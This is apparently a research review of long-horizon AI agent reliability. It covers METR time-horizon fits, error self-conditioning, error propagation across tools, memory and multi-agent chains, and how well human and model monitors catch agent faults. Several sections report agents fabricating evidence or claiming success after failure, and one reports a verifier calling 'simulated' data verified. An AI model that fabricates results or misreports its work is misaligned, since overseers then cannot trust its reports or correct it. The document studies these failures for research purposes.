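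METR's way of fitting the curve also matters. It models the success rate as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad T_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them anyway, the fit can account for those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

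*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. METR took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its earlier fits, a penalty that made all the curves too flat. The 27-minute figure predates this correction.

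Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a task has no usable timing, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. To estimate the effect of these errors, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. From the adjusted 50% horizon, the half-life model would still predict an 80% horizon of nearly two and a half hours. METR warns against relying on the adjusted numbers.

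The gap also appeared on a different set of tasks. On METR's expanded suite of 228 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. A METR researcher gave the measured 80% horizon as 42 minutes, for what was probably the same model, in a reply to Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

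Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and METR's curve pools them. This pooling can shrink the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, even if Ord's model holds exactly for every task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half:

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
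|---|---|---|---|
| 38 minutes | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| 156 minutes | 16% | 84% | 50% |

The pooled 80% horizon is 38 minutes and the pooled 50% horizon is 156 minutes, a ratio of 0.24 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give. As tasks get longer, easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes, so the overall failure rate per minute appears to fall even though it is constant on each task.

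Matching the 27 and 289 minutes measured for Opus 4.5 would take a more extreme mixture, such as half-lives of about 37 minutes on half of the tasks and several hundred hours on the other half. Real tasks surely do not divide so neatly, but agents do tend to either pass or fail a given task consistently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if the attempts were independent.

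Researchers disagree about how much variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length affects the 80% horizon. Moss modelled this variation directly and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR researchers replied that their curve already includes hard and easy tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models, whereas Moss's method had given far lower ones. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

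### Whether agents become safer as a task goes on

Ord had mentioned pooling in a footnote in 2025, but he later abandoned the constant failure rate for a different reason. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $k=1$, the failure rate is constant, and if $k<1$, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every agent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against his earlier model and put the typical $k$ at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

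A value of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite. That is much closer to 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by the half-life model, though Ord remained puzzled by the model's results.

Zhao shows that this evidence is not enough to determine how the risk of failure changes within a task. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve could come either from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from one task to another, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises over time. Opus 4.5's ratio was 0.09, well below that limit.

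Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are easier. Zhao compared these probabilities in METR's data and found no good evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest agents tested on the original suite, the results suggested a rising rate.

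On the expanded suite, that second finding disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. But a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. Giving agents the same task at several lengths would help separate these explanations.

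Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete are least certain at the high success rates that matter most when deciding whether it can run alone. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is one twentieth of METR's.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes make later mistakes more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the facts, so the model only had to repeat this simple step.

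All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

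The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which shows that length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call "self-conditioning".

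Larger models coped better with a long history, but not with earlier mistakes in it. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse as the number of past errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation, and a conversation full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

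Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Either the training or the removal of earlier reasoning could explain the result. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not eliminate the effect, so the benefit may not extend to every model that reasons in its output.

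Two other remedies had mixed results:

- **Rechecking the total at every turn.** This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
- **Keeping only the most recent turns.** This improved accuracy because the model saw fewer of its old mistakes. It suits a running total, where the latest value is enough, but an agent that forgets an early instruction or permission may cause a different failure.

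The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the history and kept the task the same. It is weaker evidence about real agents, which choose among many actions and can receive error messages or new facts. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. This analysis had no controlled comparison, and an agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

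Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, $(1-e)^n$, if $e$ is the error rate with a clean history, because the effect starts only after the first error. It increases the number of errors that follow. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first error and 5% (an invented figure) afterwards. Over 100 steps, the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5, while the chance of an error-free run stays at 37%.

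This also reduces the value of an outside check. Assume that a supervisor catches and fixes 80% of errors, but leaves the agent's wrong output in its context, where it raises the later error rate just as an uncaught mistake would. The chance of reaching step 100 with no uncaught error is then

$$0.99^{100} + 100 \times 0.008 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 66\%.$$

The first term covers runs with no errors. The second covers runs in which the first error occurs at any of the 100 steps and the supervisor catches it and every later error. If errors were independent, 82% of runs would succeed with the same supervisor. A correction may therefore work better if the harness also removes the wrong output from the context. Sinha and colleagues did not test whether clearly marking an old answer as wrong would be enough.

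### A mathematical limit on accumulated distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about long chains of tool calls. They study agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and score how far each response departs from the facts it should contain:

$$\Delta_t = (1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,d_{\text{meaning}}.$$

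The first part measures missing and incorrect facts, weighted by importance. The second measures how much the response differs in meaning, using numerical representations of the text. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the total distortion $D(T)$ is the sum of the scores over $T$ calls.

The proof follows the best available forecast of the final total, updated after each response. Such a sequence of forecasts is a martingale, which means that the expected next value always equals the current one. Fan and colleagues assume that a response's influence on later ones shrinks by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and that each response directly affects at most $B$ later queries. If $\beta B<1$, one new response can shift the forecast by no more than $1+C$, where $C=\alpha/(1-\beta B)$ and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that measures the model's sensitivity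 to changes in its input. A standard inequality then gives

$$\Pr\left[D(T)-\mathbb{E}\,D(T) \ge (1+C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}\right] \le \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding the limit, for example 5%. The expected total grows at most in proportion to the number of calls, while the limit on deviations grows with the square root of that number, so it only doubles when there are four times as many calls.

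Fan and colleagues say that this rules out exponential growth in errors. Their measure cannot grow exponentially by definition, because it adds up $T$ scores of at most 1 and so never exceeds $T$. An agent that gave completely false answers from the fifth call onward would also show linear growth. The measure also does not account for the consequences of an answer, so one wrong digit in a payment may add very little distortion.

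The limit on deviations is also loose for short runs. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.7$, $B=1$ and a 5% risk, it allows the total after 10 calls to exceed its expected value by about 33, although the total cannot exceed 10. For their experiments, the researchers calculated a tighter limit from the dependence they measured. After 10 calls, average distortion was 5.26 for Qwen2-7B, compared with a limit of 9.15, and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, compared with a limit of 8.90. These results are consistent with the theory but test it only weakly, because the limits are so close to the maximum of 10.

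Distortion grew steadily, by about 0.5 per call, in chains of up to 60 calls. These experiments used small models and tools that always returned the same stored response. The researchers also generated each follow-up query from earlier responses with probability $\beta$, so they built part of the assumed dependence into the test. They report that raising $\lambda$ cut distortion by 80%, but $\lambda$ affects how a response is scored, not how accurate it is.

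Their practical advice is to re-ground the agent about every nine steps, which means checking its information against an authoritative source. The number comes from the time it takes for a response's influence to fall below 5%:

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.7} \approx 8.4,$$

rounded up to 9. This is a weak basis for a schedule. If influence lasts longer, with $\beta=0.9$, the formula recommends re-grounding only every 29 steps, although lasting errors would seem to call for more frequent checks. By the ninth step, most of the influence would have faded anyway. The main experiments varied $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the length of the chain, but did not compare different re-grounding intervals.

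Three of the assumptions can fail if errors feed on themselves:

- **Influence fades with time.** Two runs that differ in one response must become more alike as they continue. If a mistake raises the error rate for the rest of the run, they may move further apart.
- **Each response affects few later ones.** With $\beta=0.7$ and two later queries drawing on each response, $\beta B$ is 1.4 and the proof no longer applies. Fan and colleagues note that $\beta B<1$ is sufficient but not necessary, so errors do not have to grow out of control above that point.
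- **Re-grounding removes the past.** After a reset, the two runs must have the same distortion. That will not happen if old mistakes remain in the context and still affect the model, or if the agent has already changed something outside it.

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows how the first and third can fail. Its false premise lasted 81 turns without fading. If it had checked the chat's user list, it would have found an account with the right name, because it had mistakenly given its own account that name.

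## Where errors start and how they travel

The false premise in the Alex Turner run entered early and lasted to the end, although the log contained evidence against it. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 95 other failed runs from two public collections. In each run, several language-model agents worked together without human involvement, mostly to answer research questions. In 29 runs the system was Magentic-One, where an orchestrator agent plans the work and directs other agents that browse the web, read files or write code. In 59 it was CaptainAgent, where a manager agent assembles a team and gives each member an expert role. The other seven came from various systems.

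### From origin to symptom

For each run, the annotator finds the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure and records how it spread. Wang and colleagues call this record an episode. It covers:

- **Origin:** the step where the fault enters, the kind of fault, and the part of the system's state that it corrupts, such as a plan or a shared file.
- **Propagation:** the later steps that reuse the wrong state.
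- **Evidence:** anything in the run before the symptom that contradicted the wrong state, and whether an agent used it.
- **Detection and response:** who or what flagged a problem, what happened next, and whether that removed the wrong state.
- **Symptom:** the step at which the system gives its failing output as final, or at which the run ends.
- **Controls:** the kinds of check that would have seen the fault and could have acted on it.

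A separate instance of Anthropic's language model Claude read each run in full, followed a written protocol and cited a step for each event. Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate the same runs with this protocol, but 88 of the runs already had human labels marking the mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the origin at that exact step in 40 runs and within one step of it in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. An earlier origin does not necessarily contradict the human label, because the plan often contained a wrong assumption before an agent acted on it and made the labelled mistake.

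In those 88 runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length. The median gap was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126. The definitions lengthen these gaps somewhat, because the protocol always picks the earliest fault as the origin and the symptom is often the final answer, so an error that was visible much sooner can still have a long gap.

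In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted the agents' own plans, stored facts or beliefs. Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the most common kind of fault (42%). Fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place or calling a tool with placeholder text instead of the access key, made up 26%, and misread or dropped observations made up 11%. Only eight runs began with a fault in a tool's interface or the outside environment, the kind that fault-injection experiments usually introduce. Those experiments are therefore little help in explaining how most of these failures began, though they may still show how agents treat wrong information once they have it.

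### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In 68 runs (72%), there was evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of these the evidence was already present when the fault entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 (88% of the 68), an agent had the evidence in its input but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

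An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents tried to respond in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, but none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form.

The complete lack of successful repairs is weak evidence that agents rarely repair faults, because all 95 runs failed and the protocol records a fault only if its consequences reached the failure. If the agents had fully repaired a fault in time, the run would have succeeded or the protocol would have recorded a different fault. The sample also weakens the 88% figure, because it leaves out runs in which agents read the evidence, changed course and succeeded.

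Claude also judged which controls would have reached each fault. Several could apply to the same run, and it marked one as the most direct:

| Control | Would have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract that fixes goal and scope at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
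| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
| Policy on allowed actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests of the output | 21% | 8 runs |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separation of trusted and untrusted information | 4% | 1 run |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | None |

These are judgements about finished runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so the table is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how many failures a control would prevent. The figure for the independent judge also assumes that the judge would recognise the evidence and act on it, which the agents did not do in 60 runs. Checkpoint and restore scores low partly because saving a copy does not detect faults. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in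 35 runs if something else had detected the fault.

### Answers that no agent gave

Some failures came from the harness. Magentic-One's orchestrator regularly sends its model a request to update a progress ledger. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected that request and ended the loop. In 25 of those runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

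Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw logs for the crash text, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations. The collection's human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent. The blamed agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but it did not write the answer that the benchmark marked wrong. If the harness had reported the crash, each run would have ended in a reported failure instead of a wrong answer.

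### Early errors and late signs in coding agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied a larger set of runs, comparing 1,184 failures with 610 successes on 89 command-line tasks. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each worked in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

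The researchers marked three points in each failed run:

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The agent makes the error that determines the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The agent never makes a successful correction after this point | 12 |
| First visible sign | An output first shows that something is wrong | 16 |

Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in about the first quarter. This result comes from different tasks and human-approved labels, and it supports Wang and colleagues' finding that errors start early. It is also better evidence that signs of an error appear late, because it is based on the first visible sign instead of the final output.

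After the decisive error, failed runs stayed recoverable for a median of one step, but the time varied greatly. In 39% of them, recovery became impossible at the same step as the error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work and couldn't because it was not in a repository. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, meaning only that the agent made no successful correction afterwards. A supervisor who pointed out the wrong folder at step 23 could probably still have had the agent move the files.

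The most common cause of a decisive error was a false premise (30.7%), followed by lack of knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). In 57.9% of decisive errors, the agent misused information that was available to it.

One agent had to create a shared folder and a user group. It ran a single command to create the folder and then add the group using `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights. The command failed with an error that `sudo` did not exist, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. In fact, the folder had already been created, because the second half of the command would run only if the first succeeded. The agent built a substitute folder in its home directory and checked the settings there.

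Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor on 600 of the runs. It read only the steps up to a chosen point and judged whether the run had already locked in. It caught 18.2% of lock-in cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. About 82% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it flagged no more than 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

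This result gives reason to doubt that an independent judge would catch 74% of faults in practice. The two figures measure different things, because Claude could see the whole failed run when it assessed what the judge could catch. A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt sees only the earlier steps, which may contain no sign of trouble.

### The run's own plan and notes

An error in a plan can spread because the agent keeps consulting the plan. In 56 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault lay in a plan, a task brief or a rule for when to stop, so returning to an earlier state would have repeated the fault. Commonly, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. Fabricated facts led to a symptom after a median of five steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5.

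Unlike the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, these studies observed how errors spread and did not plant them.

Coding agents often stop an error from spreading. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took 12. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). However, agents responded to at least one sign before lock-in during 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Timing may explain part of that difference, because the first sign in a failed run often comes after lock-in.

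Once a run had locked in, agents rarely stopped:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

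An agent that repairs the wrong problem has detected that something is wrong, but it keeps the false premise and takes more steps based on it than an agent that just repeats itself. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting repair attempts that last much longer than a typical successful recovery. The limit might save time, but they did not test it, and repairs may take longer just because the tasks are harder.

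Agents claimed success with made-up evidence at some point in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a consequence of failure. Wang and colleagues traced failure to fabrication in 26% of their runs, but they counted any invented fact or placeholder, including those that agents later relied on. Fabrication can therefore cause a failure as well as hide one.

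### Memory kept across turns

Some systems also store information outside the conversation and supply it to the model later. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in such a system to see how long they would last. They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns about topics such as a user's plans, preferences and routines. At turn 3, they replaced the model's reply with one that contained a false statement and followed the error for 12 turns.

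The false reply can affect later replies if the system stores it in memory or if the user bases the next question on it. To separate these paths, the researchers ran four versions of each conversation. In each version, the memory system and a second model playing the user each received either the correct or the false reply.

Let $Y_{ec}$ be the share of conversations that show the error when only the memory system gets the false reply, and $Y_{ce}$ the share when only the simulated user gets it. $Y_{cc}$ and $Y_{ee}$ are the shares when neither or both do. The effects are then

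$$\text{memory}=Y_{ec}-Y_{cc},\qquad \text{question}=Y_{ce}-Y_{cc},\qquad \text{total}=Y_{ee}-Y_{cc}.$$

The total effect on ordinary replies faded quickly, from 58 percentage points on the next turn to 4 on the twelfth for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 64 to 7 for OLMo3-7B. A direct question on the next turn about the false statement revealed the error more often, with effects of 94 and 77 points. The memory path generally had a stronger and more lasting effect than the question path, and their combined effect usually did not exceed the sum of their separate effects.

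An error can therefore disappear from ordinary replies while the system still stores it. Someone who supervises only the replies could think the error was gone until a later question brought it back.

The results cover only errors that entered memory, because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the false statement was stored and the correct reply left the memory clean (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). The results do not show how often a memory system would store a mistake that the model made on its own.

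How long an error stayed in memory depended on how the system stored it. In the main experiment, a model rewrote one running memory after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out. A second design saved each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant entries for each question. The false entry stayed in storage but could affect a reply only when retrieved. Rewriting could drop true information in the same way it dropped the error, so it is not clearly safer.

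Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the Qwen system two turns after the false reply first took effect. They replaced the memory, the dialogue or both with clean versions, then measured how often direct questions still revealed the error:

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| Dialogue only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
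| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Correcting only the conversation left most of the problem in place. The nearly complete repair needed clean copies from before the error, so a real system would have to save them and identify the right one to use. The experiment used two small chat models without tools. An agent that can make payments or delete files might act on a false memory before it fades.

### Messages between agents

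Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors usually shrink along a chain of agents. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that reference facts and a model judge supported less.

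In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. As claims passed from one agent to the next, 54.6% of those tracked became correct or less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% became worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, which lowers the score without correcting anything. Of the claims tracked, 3.8% had been correct before an agent distorted or removed them.

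The main comparison has a serious flaw because each model seems to have stayed in the same position in the chain. The average scores for GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B exactly match those for the first, second and third positions. The improvement could therefore come partly from ending the chain with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

In a separate test that varied the order of the models, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders that put it last. A later position therefore seems to help, but by about 0.08 to 0.09 instead of the 0.15 in the main result. The reported drop in factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769, may also depend on which model answers last, since accuracy stayed at about 0.79 when GPT-5.3 did.

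Jamshidi and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes, but Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors and controlled which agents received them. They used three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, including a chain, a vote and a debate. The agents answered questions that required information from several Wikipedia articles. In one condition, every agent that read the shared input saw the same error, and in the other, only one agent saw it.

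Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the agents shared the error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared the error. The loss also depended on how the agents were organised. With the 14-billion-parameter model, shared errors cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with rounds of feedback.

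Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA to predict how far an error will spread. They run the same question with and without the planted error and score how much each agent's input and output change. For agent $v$,

$$x_v^{\text{in}} \approx A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} \approx M_v x_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $f_v$ contains the planted change and any changes in messages from earlier agents. The matrix $A_v$ describes how these combine in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how strongly the agent's output responds. REPA estimates both from practice runs, then follows the predicted changes from agent to agent to the final answer.

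A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an error does more damage when several agents receive it. Suppose three agents each pass on 60% of a change to a fourth, whose answer shifts by 30% of the change in each message. If one of the three receives an error, the fourth agent's answer shifts by $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ of the error's original size. If all three receive it, the answer shifts by $3 \times 0.18 = 0.54$. An error shrinks along a simple chain when each agent passes on less than it receives, but several weakened copies can still add up when they reach the same agent.

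REPA was good at ranking conditions by how much they would spread errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicts the final change directly from the planted one. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. REPA measures how a run with a planted error differs from a run without one, and the run without one may itself be wrong.

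The same approach can help find the agent that needs repair. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, while looking for the largest local change identified it 43% of the time. The disabled agent returned a placeholder message that no answer was available, which is much easier to spot than a plausible false claim. In a separate test, restoring the instructions of one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of healthy teams.

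These experiments suggest that another agent is most useful as a check when it has information the error has not affected. CaptainAgent's team members often lacked such information. In about 20% of its runs in Wang and colleagues' sample, the failure began before the team started work, typically because the manager had passed on a garbled or substituted task. The team members could check one another's answers, but they had never received the user's original question.

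## What human supervisors catch and miss

A person who supervises an agent usually knows the original request, which CaptainAgent's team members never received. This gives the supervisor an independent basis for judging the work, but five things still have to happen before supervision prevents a failure:

1. The supervisor sees the action or its result.
2. They have evidence that would expose the error.
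3. They recognise what the evidence means.
4. They intervene before the harm occurs.
5. Their correction works.

If $p_k$ is the chance that step $k$ succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of preventing the failure is

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5.$$

To prevent a failure, a supervisor must see the action, have enough evidence to assess it, judge it correctly, respond in time and make a correction that works. A supervisor who succeeds at each of these five steps 90% of the time prevents only 59% of failures, and one who always fails at one step prevents none. An approval gate helps the reviewer see the action and respond in time, but it does not supply the evidence, the judgement or a working correction.

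*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which supervision failed at several of these steps. Participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. Two participants realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent did not provide them.

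### Defects that passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured more exactly where people go wrong by giving 36 participants six short Python tasks and a coding agent that edited the file directly. For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. The silently defective code passed the supplied checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

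In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

The researchers traced how far participants got in 71 cases with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
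|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Participant checks more than the study required | 65 | 92% |
| A check targets a risk in this task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produces evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognises the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixes it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total fixed to 28 of 71 (39%). Most participants did check the code, but the most common reason they missed defects was their choice of what to check. In 23 cases, they only reran an existing example, asked the agent in general terms to check its work, or did something similar. In five others, they had output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

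Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into the repair.

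After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although the share who made an extra check stayed at about 91%. Their checks were more relevant, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work, since one participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap.

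People may also pay closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. The overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed the code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12.

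### Reading the agent's own record

Participants in the programming study could run the code to test it, but someone who returns to an agent's finished web search often has only the answer and the agent's record of how it reached that answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on how well people find errors in such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots, and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

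In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The finished result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. One participant who had added side dishes to the pizza order believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Participants also found the log long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

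The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions in order, a cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Correct judgement of wrong answers | Correct judgement of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
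| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows the agent's steps but gives little detail about how well it carried them out. The comparison is only exploratory because each design came with different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

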